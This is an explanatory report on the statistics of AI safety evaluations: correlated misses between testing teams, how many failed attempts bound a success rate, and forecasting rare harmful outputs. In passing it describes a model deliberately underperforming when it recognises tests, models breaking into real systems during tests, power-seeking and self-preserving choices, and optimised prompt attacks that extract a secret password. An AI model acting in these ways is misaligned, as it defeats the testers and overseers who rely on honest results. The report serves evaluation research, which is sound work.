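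The 1% figure also depends on the teams having different blind spots. Suppose instead that a fifth of each team's misses are common-cause misses, which every team would make because, for example, nobody has thought of the relevant pathway to harm. Both teams then miss 2% of positive cases for common causes. Each team misses another 8% for its own reasons, and these misses coincide in about 8% × 8%, or 0.64%, of positive cases. The joint miss rate is therefore about 2.6%.

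| Teams | Joint miss rate, independent | Joint miss rate, one-fifth common-cause | Chance of no miss in 25 cases, one-fifth common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 51% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2% | 60% |

The second team still helps a lot, but the third adds little and later ones almost nothing. Choosing a second team that works differently would help more than adding a third. If only a tenth of misses were common-cause, two teams would jointly miss about 1.8% of positive cases, fewer than three teams miss in the table.

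Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. For systems such as aircraft controls, they proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independent work need not lead to independent failures. Let θ (theta) be the share of all programs the teams might write that would fail on a particular input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

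P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Unless every input is equally hard, programs written separately still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In one hypothetical example from the paper, using five versions improved reliability about a hundredfold, but the improvement would have been more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent.

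The formula also applies to AI evaluations if θ is the share of competent teams that would miss a particular positive case. If θ averages 10%, that average contributes 1 percentage point to the joint miss rate, and the variance of θ contributes the rest. The joint miss rate of 2.6% in the example corresponds to a standard deviation in θ of about 13 percentage points, which reflects how much the cases differ in how hard they are to catch.

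Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable if most programs fail on some inputs. A majority vote among evaluation teams would have the same weakness, since it would overrule the one team that had found a way to bring out a hidden ability. If any one team's finding is enough, adding teams always lowers the miss rate, down to the share of cases that every team would miss.

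Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and the rest succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would imply if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

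About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Some faults appeared at both universities, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with other versions. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result came from one small program and did not show that N-version programming never works. It would be wrong to apply their factor of ten to AI evaluations, but the reason for the shared faults, that people who solve the same hard problem tend to overlook the same things, probably does apply.

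Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing might remove the unusual faults and leave the shared ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Similarly, as evaluation teams copy each other's best methods, each team could miss less, but a larger share of the remaining misses may be common to all of them.

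### Shared causes in AI testing

Companies that look independent may use the same testing supplier. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that one outside firm was involved in incidents where all three developers' models broke into real systems during tests. According to Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises with the testing company Irregular and dated back to April. Anthropic found them only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. These incidents were failures to contain the models, not missed capabilities, but if a supplier's tests leave out a dangerous pathway, every client's evaluation may have the same gap.

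AI models that grade or search test results can share blind spots too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those figures probably overstate the shared blind spots, because a surprising event makes even careful forecasters wrong in the same direction. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* removed the agreement expected from accuracy alone and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Errors may therefore be less independent in a panel of the best models than in a panel of weaker ones.

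*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any claim that models agree too much depends on the choice of baseline. The simplest baseline uses only each model's overall accuracy, so it treats all questions as equally hard, an assumption Eckhardt and Lee rejected. A baseline that accounts for difficulty can make the same models look less alike. The choice of baseline matters for explaining why models agree, but a developer relying on two graders mainly needs to know how often both miss the same dangerous result, whatever the reason.

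A model that recognised tests and deliberately underperformed in all of them would be an extreme example of a shared cause of misses. Kaur argues that if one such strategy determines everything the testers see, combining more tests cannot reveal more than the strategy allows.

### Is "no miss ever" the right target?

The *s*ᴺ calculation treats every miss as equally bad, but tests are most likely to miss models just above the threshold, which are usually the least dangerous of those above it. Common-cause misses are an exception, because if nobody tests a pathway, a model can be far over the threshold there and still pass.

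Most misses may also not lead to a catastrophe, because nobody with the intent and resources to misuse the ability finds it in time. Suppose one in a hundred does. With 2.5 expected misses a year, the annual risk of catastrophe is about 2.5%, far below the 93% chance of at least one miss. A 2.5% annual risk is still very high for a catastrophe, and over ten such years the risk is about 22%.

A better target would therefore limit expected harm, which is the chance of a miss multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over all positive cases. If the harms add up, clustering leaves this total unchanged. Clustering makes matters worse if society could cope with one disaster but not with several at once. If a single miss could end civilisation, clustering helps slightly, because the same expected number of misses falls in fewer years.

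The harm from a miss also depends on whether anyone can undo the release. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber abilities, and later had OpenAI limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no such order can recall them. Stanford HAI found that developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an interface they control, and that unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release.

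Suppose a developer takes three months to notice a miss and restrict a hosted model, while the same model's weights, if published, would remain useful to attackers for five years. Publishing the weights would then expose the public for 20 times as long and, if the danger is constant over time, make a miss 20 times as harmful. Kaur applies the rule for choosing a cut-off to the decision to release a model after a clean test. With a base rate of 10%, a false alarm rate of 10% and a miss 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a pass justifies releasing the hosted model if the evaluation's sensitivity is at least 92%. For open weights, where a miss is 2,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, sensitivity must be at least 99.6%.

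The difference is smaller if the harm comes quickly. Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't take back a weapon design it has already given someone, and anyone who steals its weights can use them much as if the developer had published them. The developer also has to notice the miss before it can respond. Open weights may help here, because outside researchers can study the model freely and warn defenders about an ability the developer overlooked, though they can't remove the copies attackers already have.

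A "no miss" target is therefore most useful for releases that nobody can reverse, such as those with open weights. If 5 of the year's 25 positive cases involved open weights, a 95% chance of catching all five would require a sensitivity of 99.0%, compared with 99.8% for all 25. Adding more evaluators with the same blind spots would not be enough to reach 99.0%. If those blind spots kept the joint miss rate at 2%, the chance of missing at least one of the five would still be almost 10%.

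## How many failed attempts show that a model cannot do something?

To catch 99% of dangerous models, testers must at least make enough attempts for a rare success to show up. Repeated failures put an upper limit on a model's success rate *p*, though no number of them can show that *p* is exactly zero. Testers can calculate how many failures they need for a given limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the upper limit by finding the value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would be only 5% likely:

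(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all *n* attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is close to 3/*n* once *n* is above 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A model with a higher success rate would have had a more than 95% chance of succeeding at least once. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of it when many were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

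| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on *p* | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The limit is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, and it is usually a poor guess at the true rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits in later decisions to be conservative may backfire. A developer that assumed a 26% success rate for every model that failed all ten attempts would treat a weak model and a nearly capable one alike. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the result with whatever else is known about the rate.

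Tests of AI agents often use about ten attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks for models to attack. In April 2026, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The model did not complete "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

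A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier version had also made ten attempts and the two were equally able, three successes in the 20 attempts would all fall to the newer version by chance about 11% of the time. The newer version was probably better, since it also completed the corporate network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. But ten failures would have been too few to show that the earlier version could not complete Cooling Tower.

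### How low does the success rate have to be?

A 1% success rate may sound harmless, but a user can try more than once. With *k* independent tries, the user succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Combining this formula with the upper limit gives the number of failures that testers need. If they want 95% confidence that a user with *k* tries has at most a probability ε of succeeding, they need

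*n* = *k* × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

Testers need 58 attempts for each of the user's tries if ε = 5%, and 298 if ε = 1%. If they make only as many attempts as the user will, their upper limit on the user's chance of success is 95%. A hundred failures in testing are therefore weak evidence that an attacker with a hundred tries would fail.

Attempts can be cheap. According to AISI figures in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hundred attempts would therefore cost an attacker between about $120 and $8,500. To show that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 5,800 failed attempts, costing about $7,000 with DeepSeek and $500,000 with Opus. Even with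 Opus, 299 attempts would cost only about $25,000, which a large developer can easily afford. But testers might do better to spend some of that money on longer attempts, because AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the maximum length AISI allowed.

Extra tries help most when the user can easily tell which one worked. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) distinguish between a model producing a right answer among many and the user being able to pick it out. Users can check a program by running a set of tests, and a proof by using a proof checker. Similarly, an attacker can test an exploit by seeing whether it opens the target system.

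Without such a check, the user has to choose among the model's answers. If the most common answer is wrong, taking more samples only makes the user more likely to pick it. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's protocols for growing a virus would work for a novice, who can find out only by spending two months on each. In five years the novice could try 30 of them, with a 26% chance of success. An attacker with a 1% success rate per exploit could make 30 tries in an afternoon. The same success rate is therefore usually more dangerous in cybersecurity than in biology, though the difference is smaller if an expert or another AI system can reject bad protocols before anyone enters a laboratory.

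The formula needs the success rate on a particular task, and an average over many tasks can mislead. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and repeated attacks with 159 harmful prompts. The formula fitted each individual problem and prompt, but in most cases the average success rate rose much more slowly with the number of tries, because a few problems or prompts had extremely low success rates.

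For example, a model that succeeds 10% of the time on one task in ten, and never on the others, has an average success rate of 1%. Putting that average into the formula gives a 63% chance of success in 100 tries, but 100 tries at each task would solve only one task in ten. An attacker who is free to choose the task will choose one the model can solve, and will almost certainly succeed within 100 tries.

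### Attacks with several steps

Testers sometimes split a long task into steps and start the model at each one. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues did this with a four-step task, and two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what one model's 40 failures would imply about an agent that keeps trying.

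The answer depends on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. If each failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. With a small success rate *p* at each step, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts at single steps is then about *Bp*⁴. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (*Bp*)⁴/24, which grows much faster with *B*. The 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that the chance of finishing is below 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase progress (185 by a computer-assisted proof), but for only 10 if they do not. An intruder keeps his progress if he still has access to the network after a failed step, but has to start again if the defenders throw him out.

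Splitting the task into steps makes a small number of failures seem like much stronger evidence. At 97.5% confidence, 40 failures at the whole task would limit its success rate to 8.8%, while 40 failures at each of the four steps would limit it to 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. This gain depends on the chance of success at each step staying below the measured limit whatever has happened before. If one trick unlocks all four steps, the whole task may be as likely to succeed as a single step. The agent may also reach a step in a better position than the one testers prepared, or find a route that skips it.

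### How far does a clean result change the odds?

Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often a model gives harmful outputs. The rate is *p* if the model is risky and half of that if the risk is acceptable. After *n* independent prompts without a harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If *p* is 1%, a clean result on all of them multiplies the odds that the model is risky by about 0.07, which is strong evidence. The same result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. If *p* is 0.1%, it multiplies the odds by 0.77, so even odds fall only to about 3 to 4.

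To cut the odds tenfold, testers need 458 prompts at a rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the most that is feasible. Below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on that many prompts would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The paper does not assume that weapons of mass destruction fall into this range, since nobody has measured the rates well. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline outputs can raise a rate enough to make testing feasible.

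The next table gives Kaur's "false-certification" probabilities, which are the chances that a model produces no harmful output in the whole test.

| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

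The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight have at least 299, enough for a clean result to rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, but none has enough to rule out 0.1%. The suites are worse for comparing models. The chance of detecting a difference between a model with a rate of 0.5% and one with a rate of 1% ranges from 15% for XSTest to 59% for SafetyBench, and raising it to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

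These results come from the sizes of the suites and assumed harm rates, so they are not a ranking of the suites' quality. XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur also finds that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. This is true but easy to misread, because seeing only one harmful output also suggests that the model is the safer kind. A risky model should produce about five in such a test.

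In a test of ability, a single genuine success is decisive, unlike a single harmful output, because it proves that the model can do the task. The natural comparison is therefore between a model that succeeds at rate *p* and one that cannot succeed at all. The likelihood ratio of *n* failures is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, it takes 230 failed attempts, instead of 458, to cut the odds that the model can do the task tenfold.

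Capability testers also have more control over *p*. Kaur's harm rates mostly describe what a model tends to do when given a fixed set of prompts, whereas capability testers can look for better prompts and tools. If these raise a dangerous model's success rate from 0.1% to 10%, the number of failures needed to rule out that rate falls from 2,995 to 29. When successes are rare, raising the success rate a hundredfold helps about as much as making a hundred times as many attempts. Without better elicitation, testers may have to estimate rates too low to observe.

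### Why trials count for less than their number

All these calculations assume independent trials, but many tests group related trials into families, such as variants of one template. As with clustered misses, testers can correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is now the number of trials in each family.

Measured values of ρ vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small model on school mathematics problems, using many variants of each template, and found a ρ of about 0.74. Scores on a 100-problem test varied from one draw of problems to another with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. By the formula, ten templates with ten problems each give only as much information as 13 independent problems.

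For programming tasks from the same code repository, Qiu found a ρ of about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories were equivalent to about 26 chosen at random. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.90. This gives a design effect of about 40, so all its questions together are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.20. Kaur's example value of 0.1 is therefore reasonable for varied tasks but much too low for rewordings of the same task.

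Suppose a model fails 300 attempts, ten variants of each of 30 templates. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on *p* would be 1%. With a ρ of 0.04 it is about 1.4%, and with 0.74 it is about 7%. These limits are rough, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average and does not exactly describe the chance of seeing no successes.

A clean result also gives no information about ρ, because there are no successes to show which attempts succeed together. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a paper on attacks on AI agents' memory, reports no successes in 141 trials across nine test configurations. The upper limit on the success rate is 2.7% if all the trials are independent, but about 30% if each configuration counts as one trial.

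Testers may be able to use a value of ρ estimated from models that do succeed at some of the tasks. Qiu used the results of ten earlier AI systems on the programming tasks to predict how much the spread of scores would grow for 119 others when the tasks came from fewer repositories. With two or more repositories, the predictions were within 3% of the typical system's result. They were less reliable for individual systems, whose values of ρ varied about tenfold.

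Repeated attempts at a task all count in full if the question is whether a model can do that task with that particular prompt. Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between attempts at the same problem beyond what the problem's difficulty explains. But if the question is how often the model succeeds across a whole class of tasks, repeated attempts at one of them soon add almost nothing. However many there are, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If ρ is 0.1, that limit is ten. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI systems name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. With a ρ of 0.26, the 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones.

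Testers therefore have to divide their attempts between trying more tasks and trying each task more often. If they spread 1,000 attempts evenly over 100 tasks, a model that can do only one of them, with a success rate of 10%, has a 35% chance of failing every attempt. Fewer tasks with more attempts each would make a success more likely, but only if the task the model can do were still included.

The scoring can also miss successes. When a study reports zero adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. If a scorer recognises only half of a model's successes, 299 trials with no recorded success limit *p* to about 2% instead of 1%. Having the same AI grader score an answer repeatedly helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error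 in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one answer by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### When a whole campaign is one trial

An expert red-teamer might send a hundred messages to a model, basing each one on the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial because the messages are not independent. A second trial has to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur considers counting every message as a trial the mistake most likely to make a clean result look like stronger evidence than it is.

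A single campaign can provide a lot of evidence if it separates dangerous models from harmless ones. If a campaign that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds of danger fall ninefold. Matching that with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them, at harm rates of 0.1% for dangerous models and 0.05% for harmless ones. A second independent campaign with the same flag rates that also finds nothing would bring the total reduction to 81-fold.

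Now suppose that the campaign flags 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of harmless ones, perhaps because the experts are impressed by advice that anyone could find online. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67. Clean results from five independent campaigns of this kind provide less evidence than one clean result from the better campaign. Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations, but they show why testers cannot interpret a failed attack from the attack success rate, the usual measure of how good a red-teaming method is. A method that succeeds against every model has a perfect attack success rate but cannot distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

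The likelihood ratio requires both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports how often its campaign detects the ability in models known to have it. The false alarm rate is harder to estimate, because the developer first has to establish that some models are harmless. If the developer can only put an upper limit on the false alarm rate, using that limit gives a conservative estimate of how strongly a clean result suggests that a model lacks the ability.

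### What developers would have to report

Kaur reviewed nine documents that AI companies published with their models, including the GPT-4 technical report and the system card for Claude Opus 4. Only one result in them gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials, and none gave the correlation between trials. Even exact numbers can be incomplete. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot work out how often a single response was harmful. Kaur's review was preliminary and dealt with harmful outputs. Reports on ability are sometimes clearer. AISI, for example, reported 3 successes in 10 attempts.

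For each type of harm, Kaur wants developers to state what counts as one trial, how many trials and harmful outputs there were, and how many responses they sampled per prompt. Kaur also wants them to report the correlation, the upper limit with and without a correction for it, the rates at which the procedure flags dangerous and harmless models, and the strongest claim the result supports. Developers would choose in advance the smallest effect the test must be able to detect. They already have most of this information when they run the test. If they suspect that a harm is too rare for any feasible test to detect, they would say so and name the other evidence they are relying on.

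Trials with people need a similar standard, because a finding of "no significant difference" may mean only that the trial was too small. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends making trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase in harmful ability that would matter. If a trial finds no significant difference, researchers should use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an increase of that size. The laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI access, but that result would support a claim of safety only if the data also ruled out a dangerous effect.

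## Can very rare successes be predicted from tests that saw none?

Testers need about three million failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than once in a million attempts. They may need far fewer tests if each one records more than a pass or a fail. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a developer can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer was even if the model never gave it. Engineers similarly use a century of river levels to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood.

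### Extending a line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, borrow the flood engineers' tool, extreme value theory, to predict how a model will respond to the most dangerous of many queries. The method has five steps:

1. Draw *m* test queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability *p*, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the dangerous behaviour.
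3. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*, from minus infinity at *p* = 0 to plus infinity at *p* = 1.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of *S*, the share of queries that score at least as high. This share is about 1/*m* for the top score and 10/*m* for the tenth. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
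5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use. The score there, ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, is the forecast for the worst query, and *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

The straight line is an assumption. For many kinds of data, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three standard distributions. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, log *S* falls in a nearly straight line at high scores.

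In an invented example, testers try 1,000 queries. The worst query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), the tenth worst has 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the eight between them lie on the same line. Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% therefore multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the worst query's exponent by two-thirds again.

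| Queries | Exponent | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

If the testers had sampled one answer to each of their 1,000 queries, they would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of seeing the behaviour. The same line gives about a 10% chance that the behaviour appears at least once in 100,000 queries after deployment, with one answer each.

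The exponent shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows, so the forecast probability approaches 1. The method can therefore suggest that a success is unlikely within a given number of queries, but it can't show that a model is unable to succeed.

The method also needs at least some elicitation probabilities above zero. If testers estimate them by sampling answers and every answer fails, every score is minus infinity and testers can't fit a line. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by calculating the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence. This is harder to do for an exploit, because a model could write it in many different ways.

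### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely each query was to make a model produce a specific sentence containing a harmful fact. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

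The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time, so typical queries did not predict the worst ones well. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

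In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. They also forecast how often Claude would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. All these experiments measured whether a model would reveal a fact or choose an option, not whether it could complete a long, difficult task, so they are better evidence about safeguards and tendencies than about the abilities that capability thresholds describe.

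The main later test gave worse results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic to measure how likely eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, were to begin a reply with an offensive word. For every model, forecasts from 44 test prompts were too low at some number of deployment prompts. At each model's worst number, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend by model size. This test was harsher than the original, whose smallest set had 100 queries, but most of the errors were underestimates, which lead to misses.

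### When the test queries leave something out

Schwarzer and Niekum show that part of the forecast error comes from noise, which tends to make the forecast too high. The top-scoring test query is usually rarer than its rank suggests, so the fitted line overestimates how common high scores are. This may be why the original forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

The rest of the error depends on the model and the queries. The forecast is too low if the true curve bends upwards beyond the test data, and too high if the scores level off near a maximum. Forecasts seem to have been too high for this reason when Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on other measures, such as the length of replies. Testers cannot see either bend if it starts beyond their highest score.

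A rare kind of query can cause a sudden jump. In one experiment, a model was told never to reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer search had optimised against it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the line described only the ordinary prompts.

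The forecast also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the typical error rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still differ by any amount in their extremes.

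If testers have reason to believe that high-scoring queries are at most ρ times as common in use as in the test, they can allow for the mismatch by making the forecast for ρ*n* queries instead of *n*. In the invented example, a ρ of 10 would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1 in 60 to 1 in 15. But it is hard to put a limit on ρ for an attacker who keeps revising prompts in response to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues left that case for later work.

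Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error about sixtyfold. Their early attempts on real prompts left models replying mostly in asterisks, but a gentler version cut the squared error about threefold while the model still answered ordinary prompts normally. This could help a developer make its own model more predictable, but an outside tester has to test the model as given.

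### Making rare answers common

In importance sampling, testers alter the model so that it gives dangerous answers more often, and then sample from the altered version. To correct for the change, they weight each dangerous answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original gives a certain answer once in 100,000 tries and the altered version gives it once in 100. A thousand samples from the altered version should contain about ten such answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 10 × (1/1,000) ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. A thousand samples from the original would almost certainly contain none.

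Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often five small open models give harmful answers by shifting the models' internal activity in a direction associated with such answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

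Experiments with ordinary sampling had already shown why small tests mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling.

An accurate estimate for one wording of a request may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rephrase requests without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for one request, but 1.5 in 1,000 for a rewording of it. The researchers could still use the estimates for 30% of 7,725 rephrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, though this meant extrapolating to a set only about twice as large.

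The altered model must also produce every important kind of dangerous answer often enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls failing to do so under-coverage. Suppose the original model in the example can also succeed in another way, nine times in 100,000, but the altered model does so only once in a million. A thousand samples from the altered model will probably miss these answers, and the estimate will be ten times too low. If one does turn up, its weight of 90 will push the estimate to about 9%, which is 900 times too high.

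Testers may also want to know how often a rare output appears across random inputs, rather than in answers to one fixed query. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) named this problem low probability estimation. On small models, it compared importance sampling, which searched for inputs that trigger the output, with extrapolation from the model's internal values. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation.

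*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisited the problem using models of one, two and four layers and outputs as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and estimated their probability as zero. Extrapolation avoided zero estimates but tended to overestimate.

Their own method, multilevel splitting, starts with many simulated internal states of the model and keeps those closest to producing the rare output. It then makes varied copies of these and repeats. The probability is the product of the shares that survive each round, so if half survive each time, twenty rounds reach about one in a million. This method was generally the most accurate when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they should if a miss is far worse than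 a false alarm, the extrapolation method did better because it overestimated.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a related method on partly written answers, periodically shifting sampling effort away from common kinds of answer. The method needs no extra training.

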